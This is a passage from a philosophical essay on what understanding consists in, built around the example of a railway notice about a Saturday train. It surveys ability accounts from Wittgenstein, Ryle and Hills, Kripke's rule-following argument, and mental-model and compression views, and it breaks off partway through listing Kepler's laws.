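# What understanding consists in: abilities, responsiveness, conversation and reply

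## What the question asks: kinds of understanding and their signs

Understanding is people's grasp of words, one another, texts, whole subjects, and why things happen. Philosophers of language ask how people grasp words and what others say with them. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, ask more about how people grasp explanations and subjects such as evolution or the American Civil War. Both groups disagree among themselves about what understanding consists in, and people who argue about it often have different things in mind. Large language models, AI systems trained to predict text, have made the question practical, because people now have to decide what a fluent answer from one is evidence of.

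Most of what follows uses the example of a notice at a railway station that reads "The 7:40 train does not run on Saturdays." A traveller reads it on a Friday evening and understands it. What is true of her but not of the man beside her, who can't read English?

### What there is to understand

She first understands a sentence type, a piece of English that anyone could write anywhere. Understanding the notice takes more than that. Suppose a friend photographs it and sends her the picture without saying where he is. She knows what the sentence means, but she can't tell which railway it concerns, or whether the train leaves in the morning or the evening. The British philosopher Michael Dummett, the starting point for Longworth's *A Plea for Understanding* (2009), made the same observation about "There is a sinister smell here". To know what statement a speaker made with that sentence, a hearer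 has to know something about where the speaker was. An utterance is a particular use of a sentence on a particular occasion, and a written notice counts as one. "Comprehension" is a narrower term than "understanding" and means understanding a particular utterance or text.

Understanding a text takes more than understanding each of its sentences separately. If a second line under the first reads "Passengers for the hospital should take the 8:05," someone could understand each line and still miss that the advice is for Saturdays and is there because of the missing train.

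Suppose the 7:40 does not run on Saturdays because it is the school train. A person can understand the notice without knowing this reason, while a timetable planner from Munich can understand the reason but be unable to read the notice. The planner also understands a subject, the running of a railway, in which this train is one small part. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes linguistic understanding from the kinds that epistemologists mostly study: understanding that something is so, understanding why it is so, and understanding a subject matter. Stephen Grimm, one of the epistemologists it covers, suggests thinking of a subject matter as a structure whose parts depend on one another in various ways.

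The question "does she understand?" has no answer until someone says what she is supposed to understand. An argument that holds for understanding a theory may not hold for understanding a sentence.

### Understanding and knowing a fact

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) holds that understanding, unlike a piece of knowledge, generally can't stand alone. A person can know that it is raining by opening her eyes, while knowing next to nothing about what rain is or when it will stop. Even understanding why a coffee cup spilled involves connecting the spill with the knee that jolted the table. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook, and so knows a lot but may understand very little of it.

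A person can learn that one claim is true because of another and still not understand why it is true. Alison Hills, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, imagines someone who accepts on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. He may have little sense of how the two claims are related. Similarly, if a clerk tells the traveller that the 7:40 does not run on Saturdays because the school is shut, she can repeat this without understanding it. If she understands it, she will also expect no 7:40 in the school holidays, and she will be puzzled if the train is full of office workers.

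Understanding why something happened seems to require getting the cause right. In Duncan Pritchard's example, given in the Internet Encyclopedia, a man blames an arsonist for the fire that destroyed his house, when the real cause was faulty wiring. He does not understand why his house burned down, however plausible his explanation. Understanding what a sentence or a theory says has no such requirement. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, points out that one can understand astrology, or the old chemical theory of phlogiston, without believing it. Likewise, the traveller can understand the notice while suspecting that it is two years out of date.

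Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Hannon uses "reductionism" for the view that it is, and traces this view to Aristotle. On this view, to understand why my eyes are watering is to know that they are watering because I am chopping onions. Opponents such as Hills hold that someone can have that knowledge and still lack the grasp that understanding requires.

A parallel dispute about language concerns whether understanding what someone said is simply knowing what they said, a natural conjecture that Longworth examines in *Some Models of Linguistic Understanding* (2010). An obvious difficulty is that if a friend in Tokyo translates a station notice for me, I know what it says but still can't read it. One can reply that understanding is knowing what was said *in the right way*, but then one has to say which way that is. Longworth had already complained in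 the 2009 paper that a theory that leaves this unspecified is not very informative.

### The ability, the moment and the state

The meaning of "understand" also varies in another way. The traveller understood English last night while she was asleep. At ten past six on Friday she looked at the board and understood the notice. On Saturday morning, while brushing her teeth and thinking about something else, she still understands it.

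Dummett distinguished a "dispositional" sense of "understand", which applies to words and sentence types, from an "occurrent" sense, which applies to a particular utterance. Part of his reason was that a person can be baffled by a sentence on first hearing and then understand it on reflection. Her command of the language is the same before and after, so something else must have changed. Longworth's example is "He is too intelligent to expect us to beat." Most people can't make sense of it at first. After a moment they see the structure (he is so intelligent that nobody should expect us to beat him), though they had the means to work it out all along. They still don't know who "he" is, so they understand the sentence but not yet the utterance.

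In the 2010 paper Longworth splits the occurrent side in two and gives each part a name:

- Ability-understanding is the standing capacity, such as the traveller's command of English.
- Achievement-understanding is the episode in which she exercises that capacity successfully, the "now I see".
- State-understanding is the condition she is in afterwards, which lasts until she forgets.

Each kind of understanding can concern either what a sentence type means or what someone says with it, which makes six varieties in all. Ordinary grammar supports separating episodes from states. We say that an episode happened *in* ten seconds, but that a state lasted *for* a week. "She knew the answer in a week" only makes sense if it means that she came to know it. A feeling of things clicking often comes with the episode, but it is a separate question whether that feeling has anything to do with what understanding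 is.

Longworth leaves open whether the state is itself an ability, for instance the ability to treat what the notice says as a reason for doing one thing rather than another. If it is, her command of English is an ability to acquire further abilities. Some followers of Wittgenstein say that even occurrent understanding is an ability. Longworth sees no conflict between this and Dummett's distinction, since the moment when someone acquires an ability is also an episode.

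### Dispositions and what can hide them

A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Fragility is the standard example. In McKitrick's *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (1999), fragility is the glass's disposition, shattering is its manifestation, and striking is the circumstance that brings the manifestation about. A glass can be fragile for fifty years in a cupboard without ever shattering.

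On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) challenge this analysis. In the first, somebody has wrapped a fragile glass in packing material. The packing keeps the glass from breaking when struck, but the glass seems as fragile as ever, so it still has the disposition to break. In the second, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but a man who hates styrofoam is close enough to hear when a dish is struck, and whenever he hears that sound he rushes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, even though it seems to lack the disposition.

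Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject this description. They hold that the glass in its packing is no longer disposed to break when struck, but only to break when struck without the packing. On either description, dropping the parcel is a poor way to find out whether the glass would break without its packing.

Correctly answering questions about a notice is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. A traveller with laryngitis and her writing arm in a sling may understand the notice but be unable to answer any questions about it. If a bilingual friend supplies the answers through an earpiece, a man who reads no English can answer every question correctly.

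An ability is a disposition to succeed at something when one tries. That is close to the best-known philosophical analysis, on which a person is able to do a thing if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) records a fair amount of criticism of it, but it will serve here. The same entry separates general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player miles from any court, with no racquet, has the general ability to serve and lacks the specific one. The traveller who has left her glasses at home is in much the same situation with the notice. (The entry itself would not call understanding French an ability, because understanding a sentence is not usually an action, whereas speaking one is. Philosophers of language tend to use the word more loosely, and the looser use is the one to have in mind here.)

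The traveller can show in many ways that she understands the notice. She can act on it: if she has to be in town on Saturday she looks for a bus, and if she doesn't she turns off her alarm. She can put it in other words for a child. Knowing that tomorrow is Saturday, she infers that there will be no 7:40 tomorrow. If she trusts the notice and hears the 7:40 pull out, she infers that today is not Saturday. She also presumes that the train runs on at least some other days, since nobody puts up a sign like that about a train that never runs. She holds back from other inferences, such as that no trains run on Saturdays or that this one runs on Sundays.

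Her questions also show that she understands. She might ask whether anything else leaves at about that time, or how long the arrangement will last. She would not ask what time the 7:40 leaves on Saturdays, and if someone else asked that, she would suspect that he had not understood. If someone asks her on a Friday, "Can I catch the 7:40 tomorrow?", she answers no. If someone asks, "Is there an 8:05 on Saturday?", and the board carries only the one sentence, she should answer that the board doesn't settle the matter. A flat no would be a mistake and would suggest that she had not understood the sentence.

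### What understanding is, and how one can tell

One could claim that the list just given is what the traveller's understanding consists in, which is a constitutive claim, or that it is how we find out about her understanding, which is an evidential claim. Much of the argument between the rival accounts depends on keeping these claims apart. Longworth draws the distinction when he says that the task is to explain what it is to understand, "not simply what happens to be the case whenever we do".

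Even a perfect sign need not be the thing it is a sign of. Suppose fuel gauges never failed, so that in every car the needle stood at half when, and only when, the tank was half full. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on understanding uses a fuel gauge to separate a representation from what it represents.) The needle would be perfect evidence of how much petrol was in the tank, but the car would still run on the petrol, and the petrol level would still cause the needle's position. Similarly, if everyone who understands a sentence could answer questions about it, and nobody else could, this would not by itself prove that understanding the sentence consists in being able to answer them.

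Some philosophers make the constitutive claim outright. Besson (2010), in *Understanding the Logical Constants and Dispositions*, describes and rejects a popular view that understanding the words "if, then" fundamentally consists in being disposed to infer by the right rules. By one such rule, a person infers "the train does not run" from "if it is Saturday, the train does not run" and "it is Saturday". One can agree with Besson and still regard a person's inferences as excellent evidence that she understands the words.

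The same split runs through the grasp of whole subjects. Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, holds that a student of mathematics should not wait for an inner light to go on. He should practise the moves until he has mastered them, and the mastery is the understanding. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, disagree. Competence, they argue, is a matter of what someone succeeds in doing. Understanding is a matter of how her mind is organised, and what she does and explains gives us marks of it. They think the distinction is worth keeping because competence is hard to observe directly: we usually see a small sample of someone's performance, mostly under routine conditions, and what looked solid may fall apart when conditions change. I doubt

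 that this settles it, a follower of Brandom might answer: a small sample is poor evidence of mastery, but that does not show understanding to be anything other than mastery.

Someone who makes a constitutive claim about understanding still needs evidence. Even if the traveller's understanding simply is an ability, no single correct answer is that ability, just as no single breakage is fragility. Each answer is a manifestation, and she might have produced it by luck or with help. If understanding is an ability, a tester can be wrong only about whether the person has that ability, whereas if understanding is something that lies behind the ability, a tester could be right about everything she can do and still be wrong about whether she understands.

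This report examines several accounts of what understanding consists in. On the ability account, the traveller's understanding of the notice consists in being able to do the right things with it, such as act on it, draw inferences from it and explain it. Other accounts locate her understanding inside her, either in a mental model whose parts are related as the parts of the situation are, or in a conscious experience of the meaning. Another holds that to understand is to be open to change by what one hears or reads, because of what it means, as when the notice leads her to rule out Saturday's 7:40. Some hold that speakers and hearers achieve understanding together, by checking and correcting until they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. On the reply account, to understand the notice is to be ready to respond fittingly to questions and remarks that someone might make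 about it.

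## Understanding as an ability or disposition

People who hold the ability account usually look back to Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge and Gilbert Ryle in Oxford, both writing in the 1940s. Both philosophers argued against the idea that understanding happens inside a person and that her correct answers are only its results.

### The pupil and the number series

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a teacher getting a pupil to write out the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The teacher guides the pupil's hand at first, but whether the pupil comes to understand then depends on how he reacts. He may write figures at random, or he may write 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, in which case we are tempted to say that he has misunderstood. Even if he eventually carries on as the teacher does, Wittgenstein thinks nobody can state how far he must get before he has mastered the system.

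An imaginary objector replies that reaching the hundredth number is only *applying* one's understanding. The understanding itself, he says, is a state that the correct use comes from. Wittgenstein suspects the objector is thinking of something like having an algebraic formula in mind. But people can apply a formula in more than one way, so we would still have to see how the pupil applies it to find out whether he has understood.

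It is more tempting to think of understanding as an inner state when it comes suddenly. A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B watches, and B exclaims "Now I can go on!" Something seems to have happened in B at that moment. *Philosophical Investigations* lists several things that might have happened, and in each case B writes 41 next. Perhaps B had been trying out formulas, hit on n² + n − 1 when A had got as far as 19, and found that 29 fitted. Perhaps he noticed that the differences were 4, 6, 8, 10. He may have recognised the series at once, as most people would recognise 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. Or he may just have carried on, perhaps with a feeling of "That's easy!", which Wittgenstein compares to the quick breath one takes when slightly startled.

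Wittgenstein spreads the rest of his argument over a dozen or so short remarks and does not number his premises, but there are roughly five:

1. None of these occurrences is enough for understanding. The formula might come into the head of someone who never learned algebra, and be no more use to him than a line from a song in a language he doesn't speak.
2. None of them is necessary either. B can get there by the differences without thinking of the formula. It might even be that nothing occurs to him at all, except that he suddenly says "Now I know how to go on", and then does.
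3. Suppose we found some process that took place in every case of understanding. We would still need a reason for saying that this process *was* the understanding. And if the process is hidden, it is hard to see what B was going by when he said that he understood.
4. Understanding does not go on in time as a mental process does. Someone can be in pain continuously since yesterday, and can say when the pain eased. "I have understood this word since yesterday" is fine, but "continuously?" is an odd thing to ask about it.
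5. What entitles B to say that he can go on is his circumstances. He has learned algebra and has used such formulas before, and people who think of the formula do generally continue the series.

Wittgenstein concludes that understanding is not a mental process, and that "understand" is closely related to "can", "is able to" and "has mastered a technique". He would rather call B's exclamation a signal than a description of a mental state. Other people judge from what B does next whether he was right to give it.

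The first two premises are convincing about anything B might be conscious of, but less so about his brain, since he might understand without thinking of any formula and still depend on a mechanism he knows nothing about. Wittgenstein discusses this possibility in connection with reading aloud. He calls such mechanisms hypotheses that sum up what we observe, and asks people who are sure the mechanisms exist how much they know about them. That was a fair question at the time, but it doesn't show that nobody will ever find such a mechanism.

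The third premise would still be true after such a discovery, but it also raises a problem for the ability account. Even if everyone who understands a series can continue it, that ability may not be what the understanding consists in. Wittgenstein doesn't quite claim that it is. He even has doubts about calling a person's knowledge of the alphabet a disposition, if this means a state of some mental apparatus, because we could then check for it in two ways, by looking at how the apparatus is built and by looking at what it does. Philosophers who offer the ability account as a theory have gone further than he did.

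### Ryle on knowing how

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle distinguished knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is so, and he held that understanding is part of knowing how. He argued against the view that a person acts intelligently only by first considering a rule or a fact about what to do and then acting on it. He objected that considering a rule is itself something one can do well or stupidly. If every intelligent act had to follow an intelligent act of considering, that act would have to follow another, and nobody would ever get started. Some acts must therefore be intelligent because of the way the person does them. She adjusts to what happens, corrects her slips, and would have acted differently if the situation had been different.

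Ryle applied this to understanding what other people do. Someone who can't play chess can watch a game and see hands moving pieces of wood, but to follow the attack she needs some of the players' competence, though she can be a much weaker player. *What You Know When You Know How Someone Behaves*, a paper on this part of the book, argues that Ryle rejected two views of how we interpret other minds that became popular much later. One is that we apply a theory of what goes on in other people's heads, and the other is that we simulate it in our own. On Ryle's view, the spectator follows the moves themselves rather than inferring from them what goes on in the players' heads.

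Ryle also saw that know-how is a different sort of disposition from fragility. A fragile glass shows its fragility in one main way, by breaking. A person who knows how to play chess shows this knowledge by castling in good time, declining a bad exchange, wincing at someone else's blunder, and doing many other things that no one could list in advance.

Tying understanding to doing raises a difficulty, because many children of immigrants can follow everything their grandmother says in Polish but can answer her only in English. Ryle could say that following is itself a skill, which the grandchild uses when he laughs at the right moment or fetches the jar she asked for. This seems correct, but it gives up the idea that following a performance takes some ability to produce it. More recent versions of the account don't require this ability.

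### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills gives an account of understanding *why* something is so, such as why a house burned down or why an action is wrong. On her account, someone who understands why p, where q is the reason for p, has the relationship between p and q under her control and can manipulate it if she chooses. Hills calls this "cognitive control" and analyzes it as six abilities.

Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: not know-how*, has an example that makes them easier to follow. A man's house burned down (p) because a box of old nine-volt batteries, left over from his smoke detectors, sparked and caught fire (q). The fire marshal explains to him how this happened. If the man now understands why his house burned down, he can:

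1. follow an explanation of why p that someone else gives him, as he followed the marshal's;
2. explain why p in his own words;
3. conclude that p, or that p is probable, from the information that q;
4. do the same in a similar case, drawing the conclusion p′ from the information q′ (on hearing that a neighbour keeps loose nine-volt batteries in a drawer full of paper, he expects a fire);
5. give the right explanation, q, when he has the information that p;
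6. do the same in a similar case, giving the right explanation, q′, when he has the information that p′ (when smoke comes out of the neighbour's drawer, he can say why).

A father tells his young daughter only that a house burned down because old batteries caught fire. She believes him and can repeat this to her friends. But she has no idea how a battery could start a fire, and none of the many batteries in her own home has ever done so. Most philosophers who discuss cases like this say that she knows why the house burned down, or at least knows that batteries caused it, but does not understand why. A few say that she understands why to a very small degree.

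Hills's list of abilities is demanding, but it does not require a person who concludes that p from the information that q to be aware of doing so. Hills leaves open whether understanding consists in these abilities or is something else that gives rise to them, though she leans towards the first view.

### Abilities as the mark of understanding

In *The Mark of Understanding*, Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021) argue that "S understands X" means that S has sufficient abilities, appropriate to X, in context C. On their account, anything that goes on in S's mind matters only as a way of explaining those abilities.

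Delarivière and Van Kerkhove have two main objections to theories that identify understanding with a mental state. One is that if Euclid's understanding of geometry had been something private in his mind, nobody else could have known whether he understood it. He could have told people that he did, but telling is also something one does, and he might have been lying or mistaken. This argument is not strong as it stands, because a thing can differ from the only evidence we have for it. A driver may have only the fuel gauge to go by, but the gauge reading is not the petrol. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove think that a useful theory of understanding can't be separated from a theory of when people are justified in attributing it. Someone who distinguishes what understanding is from the evidence for it will deny this.

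Their other complaint is better. The only way to identify the right mental state for understanding why the square root of 2 is irrational seems to be to look for the state that enables people to give the proof, spot the mistake in a bad one, and say whether the same holds for the square root of 3. Philosophers who think a mental model underlies such abilities tend to identify the right model in the same way. If we found that a superb mathematician was in a quite different state from everyone else, we would add her state to the list of right ones rather than conclude that she had never understood any mathematics. This partly answers the question that Wittgenstein's third premise raises for the ability account. If someone had the ability or the state that usually accompanies it, but not both, we would judge their understanding by the ability. It is less clear that we would do so in stranger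 cases, such as Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up all its replies in a gigantic table.

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove also borrow an example from the philosopher of mathematics Jeremy Avigad. If you tell me that your friend Paolo understands group theory, and I ask what you mean, you will say that he can define a group, give examples, list all the groups with fewer than twelve elements, and do the exercises in an elementary textbook. You will not describe his mental imagery. But you might also be giving me your evidence that he understands group theory.

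Delarivière and Van Kerkhove think that someone who has learned the right answers by heart falls short of understanding because of what he can't do, not because something is missing behind his performance. He does well on the questions he has memorised and badly on nearly everything else. He can't put the answer another way, correct himself when he goes wrong, or say what would have happened if things had been different. On this account, experts who can't explain what they do can still understand it, though they would understand it better if they could. Mathematicians, for example, recognise a proof when they see one but find it notoriously hard to say what they are recognising.

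Let X be the station notice "The 7:40 train does not run on Saturdays", S a traveller who reads it, and C a Friday evening when people are planning their weekends. A colleague has taught a porter who reads no English to shake his head on Fridays whenever a passenger points at the notice and asks, "Tomorrow?" He answers that question as well as the traveller does. Then somebody changes "Saturdays" to "Sundays" on the notice. The traveller stops looking for a Saturday bus, but the porter still shakes his head. When a woman whose son takes the 7:40 to work asks whether he'll be late tomorrow, the porter cannot answer.

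On Delarivière and Van Kerkhove's view, the porter's only shortcoming is how little he can do. If he learned one performance after another until he could do everything the traveller can, at some point he would understand the notice. The account sets no exact threshold, because what is "sufficient" depends on the context. The traveller can do enough for a passenger, but perhaps not enough for someone who has to translate the notice into German. This flexibility suits large subjects, since we expect more of a signalling engineer who "understands the railway" than of a commuter. It is awkward for a single short sentence, because most of us would say that the traveller understands the notice perfectly well but doesn't know German.

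The two authors think a mathematician's ability to calculate differs from a calculator's in degree, not in kind. They accept no fixed list of abilities that every case of understanding must include, and their definition does not require S to be human.

### What is 68 + 57?

Later in his book, Wittgenstein returns to the pupil, who has now mastered the natural numbers. The teacher asks him to keep adding 2. In Ginsborg's retelling in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, the pupil has shown himself competent for numbers up to 1000, but then he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says he thought this was what he was supposed to do. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally understand "add 2" as we would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on."

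The American philosopher Saul Kripke based a famous argument on this passage in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise. All the sums she has done fit quus as well as plus. The sceptic says that if she wants to use the word as she did before, she should answer 5. Kripke asks what fact about her makes the sceptic wrong, even though nobody believes him.

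An obvious answer is that she was disposed all along to say "125" to this question, not "5". Kripke makes three objections to this answer.

A person's dispositions are finite, but addition covers every pair of numbers, including numbers too long to be read out in her lifetime. Her dispositions therefore fit plus, but they fit equally well a function that agrees with plus for all the numbers she could cope with and differs from it beyond them. The usual reply appeals to what she *would* say with a longer life and a larger memory. Kripke answers that nobody knows what a person with an enormously enlarged brain would say, and that she might go mad. If we add that she would still answer in keeping with what she means by "plus", we have assumed what we were trying to explain.

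Jerry Fodor thought this demand was too strong, because physicists use ideal gas laws without knowing everything that would happen if there really were an ideal gas. Simon Blackburn pointed out in 1984 that a glass with a finite life can still be disposed to break in any of indefinitely many places. Jared Warren, in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), appeals to how people add. Someone adding 68 and 57 first adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get 12. Each step comes from a small set that she is disposed to take, and repeating steps from this set is enough to add numbers of any length. This is an improvement, but she must also be disposed to treat the billionth column, which she will never reach, like the second. Anyone who relies on this reply has to say that she would do so if nothing interfered, and then say what counts as interference.

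People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose that she regularly forgets to carry, and so answers 115. If she means whatever she is disposed to answer, then she means some odd function for which 115 is the right value, and she has made no mistake. One reply, of a kind Blackburn made, is that she has other dispositions too, such as taking back her answer when somebody points at the carried 1 or gets her to count out the pebbles. This reply works well for careless people but less well for stubborn ones like Wittgenstein's pupil. It also needs a description of the conditions in which her answers reveal what she means, and "the conditions in which she adds correctly" would be circular.

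Kripke's third objection is that a disposition determines what she *will* say, while what she means by "plus" determines what she *ought* to say. Even a complete and flawless set of dispositions would only let us predict her answer. Anandi Hattiangadi, in *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007), replies that "125" is correct but that it doesn't follow that the woman ought to say it, since she may have good reason to lie to the person asking. If so, a dispositional theory has to explain correctness but not "ought", though the previous objection showed that explaining correctness is already hard. Ginsborg proposed in 2011 that people who learn to add acquire two dispositions together: to give a certain answer, and to regard that answer as fitting what they did before. This describes learners accurately, but it explains the "ought" partly through a sense of what is fitting, which it leaves unexplained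 and which the pupil who wrote 1004 also had.

All this concerns what makes "+" mean plus. An ability account of *understanding* can assume that the sign has this meaning because of how people in general use and teach it. Wittgenstein says something close to this when he gives the way we always use a formula, and were taught to use it, as the criterion for how someone means it. A pupil then understands "+" if she can reliably give sums. She can make mistakes and still have the ability, just as a good tennis player can serve a double fault. But the account then relies on a standard of success that it does not itself explain, which Delarivière and Van Kerkhove's definition includes through the word "appropriate". Kripke could also ask whether the habits of a whole community of adders fit plus or something stranger.

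### Is it any more than knowledge?

Hills thinks the six abilities she describes show that understanding why p is more than knowing that q is the reason for p. Sullivan accepts that the abilities are part of what understanding is, but thinks that ordinary knowledge involves abilities of the same kind. She thinks philosophers have missed this because they use "ability" for very different things. Seeing that a traffic light is red takes an ability that we exercise without trying. A detective's knack of telling which witnesses to trust is an ability to judge. A potter's ability to centre clay on a wheel lies partly in her hands, and she cannot acquire it from instructional videos alone.

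Sullivan finds nothing like the potter's skill in Hills's list of abilities. Following an explanation means understanding sentences, which anyone who learns a fact from somebody else also does. Giving one means answering a "why" question, and a person who knows a fact can already answer "whether" questions. Drawing the right conclusion is the kind of thing the detective does. As for similar cases, she argues that any real ability, including an ability to know things, has to work when conditions are slightly different. So these abilities give us no reason to think that understanding is practical know-how or more than knowledge.

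Kareem Khalifa has defended a similar view about science since 2012. He argues that philosophers can say everything worth saying about scientific understanding by talking about explanations and how people know them. In his view, the abilities that matter are those people use to tell better explanations from worse ones. Others appeal to how much a person knows. Paulina Sliwa holds that the father understands the fire better than his daughter because he knows more about why it happened.

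Sullivan is right that none of Hills's abilities is much like throwing a pot, but Sullivan's treatment of similar cases is less convincing. The daughter knows that batteries caused the fire, and her way of finding out was reliable, because if a candle had caused it, her father would have told her so and she would have believed him. But this does not enable her to work out whether the house would have burned if the box had held AA batteries, which her father can do. She used an ability to get her knowledge, while her father gained new abilities from his conversation with the marshal. She is like the man in Hills's charity example, who has only someone else's word for the reason.

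A reductionist can answer that the daughter just needs to know more facts, including facts about what would have happened in other circumstances. But the father could answer an unlimited number of questions about such circumstances, and it is hard to believe that he has a separate piece of knowledge stored for each. If the reductionist says that he need not have them stored, so long as he can work out the answers when someone asks, then knowing has become a kind of ability as well. Wittgenstein likewise linked "know" with "can". On that view of knowledge, someone can hold both that understanding is nothing more than knowledge and that it is an ability.

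### Abilities that someone cannot use

The traveller with laryngitis and her arm in a sling still understands the notice. If her understanding is an ability, how can she have it when she can't speak or use her arm?

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that abilities concern what a person would do in a range of circumstances. In their example, tape over a speaker's mouth only puts her in circumstances outside that range, and she will talk once it is off. Ordinary speech already allows for this. Wittgenstein notes that a person with no time for a walk can still say "I can walk, as far as the state of my legs is concerned". He warns against supposing that there is a complete set of conditions for walking, such that anyone who met them all could not help but walk.

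This deals with an external obstacle such as tape, but it is harder to know what to say when the obstacle is inside the person. In an example of Wittgenstein's, B says that he can go on with a series, then hesitates and can't. Was he wrong, or was he able to go on when he spoke but not afterwards? Wittgenstein says that we will give different answers in different cases. He also describes a man who suddenly remembers a tune, starts to sing it, and gets stuck. A pupil who panics in an examination but does the paper easily the next day was probably able to do it all along. If he fails again the next day, we begin to doubt that he was. The ability theorist can explain both verdicts, because what the pupil does on other occasions is our evidence for what he was able to do in the examination.

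The ability view is harder to apply when a person has no other occasions to show understanding. After a stroke, a woman may never again respond to anything she reads. Perhaps she still understands and can't show it, or perhaps she no longer understands. An ability theorist can distinguish these cases, because in the first she would respond if some obstacle were removed. But we can't tell from anything she does later which is true. If there is an answer, it must lie in the state of her brain, which is close to the view of Wittgenstein's objector that understanding is a state from which correct use comes.

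## Understanding as a mental model or a conscious experience

Suppose the woman who no longer responds to anything after her stroke still understands what she reads. Something must distinguish her from a patient who has lost understanding as well as speech. It might be a mental model of the things she reads about, or a conscious experience of what the words mean.

### Models in the head

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people think using internal models, meaning representations with a "similar relation-structure" to the process they model. An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, is a physical example. Its brass balls are nothing like planets in size or material, but they go round at the right relative speeds, so someone who turns the handle can see where the planets will be next spring. Craik thought that people use their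 internal models to make predictions in a similar way.

Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, holds that to understand something is to have a representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. Having the representation is not enough, just as a person who owns an orrery but never turns the handle learns little from it. Only mental manipulations count, because understanding is mental, so a surgeon with broken wrists can still understand the operation. The traveller who reads that the 7:40 does not run on Saturdays can remove that train from her rough picture of the week's trains and see which ones are left, whereas the porter who has learned to shake his head on Fridays has no such picture to change.

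Wilkenfeld uses practical effects to judge which representations count as understanding, so his view is close to Hills's account of "cognitive control". Unlike Hills, he requires a person's abilities to depend on a representation of the thing understood.

### Why not simply competence?

Queloz and Beckmann define understanding a domain as having a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps one predict and compress data about the domain. They compare a novice driver, who knows to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, with a mechanic. The mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid cools the engine, and that a faulty thermostat can stop the fluid from circulating, so she can work out which repair will help.

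Queloz and Beckmann propose the Proxy Hypothesis to explain why people have a concept of understanding when what they want from a mechanic is that she succeeds. We want to find people with *robust* competence, who will go on succeeding when conditions change, so that we can rely on them or learn from them. Competence is hard to observe directly, but we can ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis or say what she would do if the patient were pregnant. On their hypothesis, we ask such questions to find out whether she has a mental model, which we use as a quick guide to her competence. Understanding could not be a guide to robust competence if the two were the same thing.

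They add that robust competence can come from sources other than understanding. Achilles wins his battles mainly through strength, endurance and reflexes, while Kepler successfully predicted the planets' positions almost entirely because he grasped how they move. If both are robustly competent but only Kepler owes his competence to understanding, then competence is not enough for understanding.

The ability theorist can accept the point about Achilles. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove require abilities *appropriate to* the thing understood, and killing Hector takes a different ability from saying why a feint works. The argument from the proxy is also weaker than it looks, because asking the doctor about a pregnant patient still tests what the doctor can do, with a better-chosen question. Queloz and Beckmann rightly point out that two people with identical track records may differ in how they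 would cope with new cases, but those two people also differ in their abilities. To separate the model from the ability, we would need two people who would do the same in *every* case, although only one has a model.

### Measuring a model in bits

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin has said that "comprehension is compression". Queloz and Beckmann think this is nearly right, because anything that a person can predict she doesn't have to store separately. A model M compresses a set of observations D if and only if

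L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

L stands for length in bits. L(D) is the length of the observations written out without a model, and L(M) is the length of the model. L(D|M) is the length of the extra information, such as starting positions and exceptions to the rule, that someone with the model needs to recover the observations. It also measures how much the observations would surprise that person. An outcome that has probability P under the model takes −log₂ P bits to record, so a certain outcome takes zero bits and one with a one-in-eight chance takes three.

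Suppose a clerk records every day for 52 weeks whether the 7:40 train ran. At one bit a day, L(D) is 364 bits. The train never ran on a Saturday, and snow stopped it on four other days. Say it takes 60 bits to write down the rule "every day except Saturday", together with the weekday on which the record begins. The clerk then has to add only the snow days. Each date is a number from 1 to 364, which fits into 9 bits, so the four dates take 36 bits, and recording how many there are takes 9 more. L(D|M) is therefore 45 bits, and the total including the rule is 105 bits, less than a third of the original record.

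The rule "every day" might take only 20 bits, but listing its 56 exceptions in the same way takes another 513. The total of 533 bits is longer than the original record, so this simpler rule doesn't compress it.

The clerk could also write the four snowy dates into the rule itself. The rule would then take 96 bits, plus 9 to say that there were no exceptions, for the same total of 105. But next year he would expect no train on four days when it will probably run. Queloz and Beckmann say that people want models that fit future data but have only past data to learn from, so they also need some preference for simplicity. Queloz and Beckmann therefore suggest minimising L(D|M) + λL(M), where λ is the weight given to the length of the model. If λ is 2, the plain rule has the better score, with 45 + 120 = 165 against 9 + 192 = 201 for the rule with the dates in it.

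On this account, one person understands a domain more deeply than another if her model is more compressed, more accurate about new data, and applicable to a wider range of data. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets with a precision nobody had achieved before. But on Queloz and Beckmann's telling he had not found the pattern behind them, and so could not predict where the planets would go. Kepler reduced Brahe's records to three laws:

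- Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus.
- The line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.
- The further a planet is from the Sun, the longer it takes to go round.

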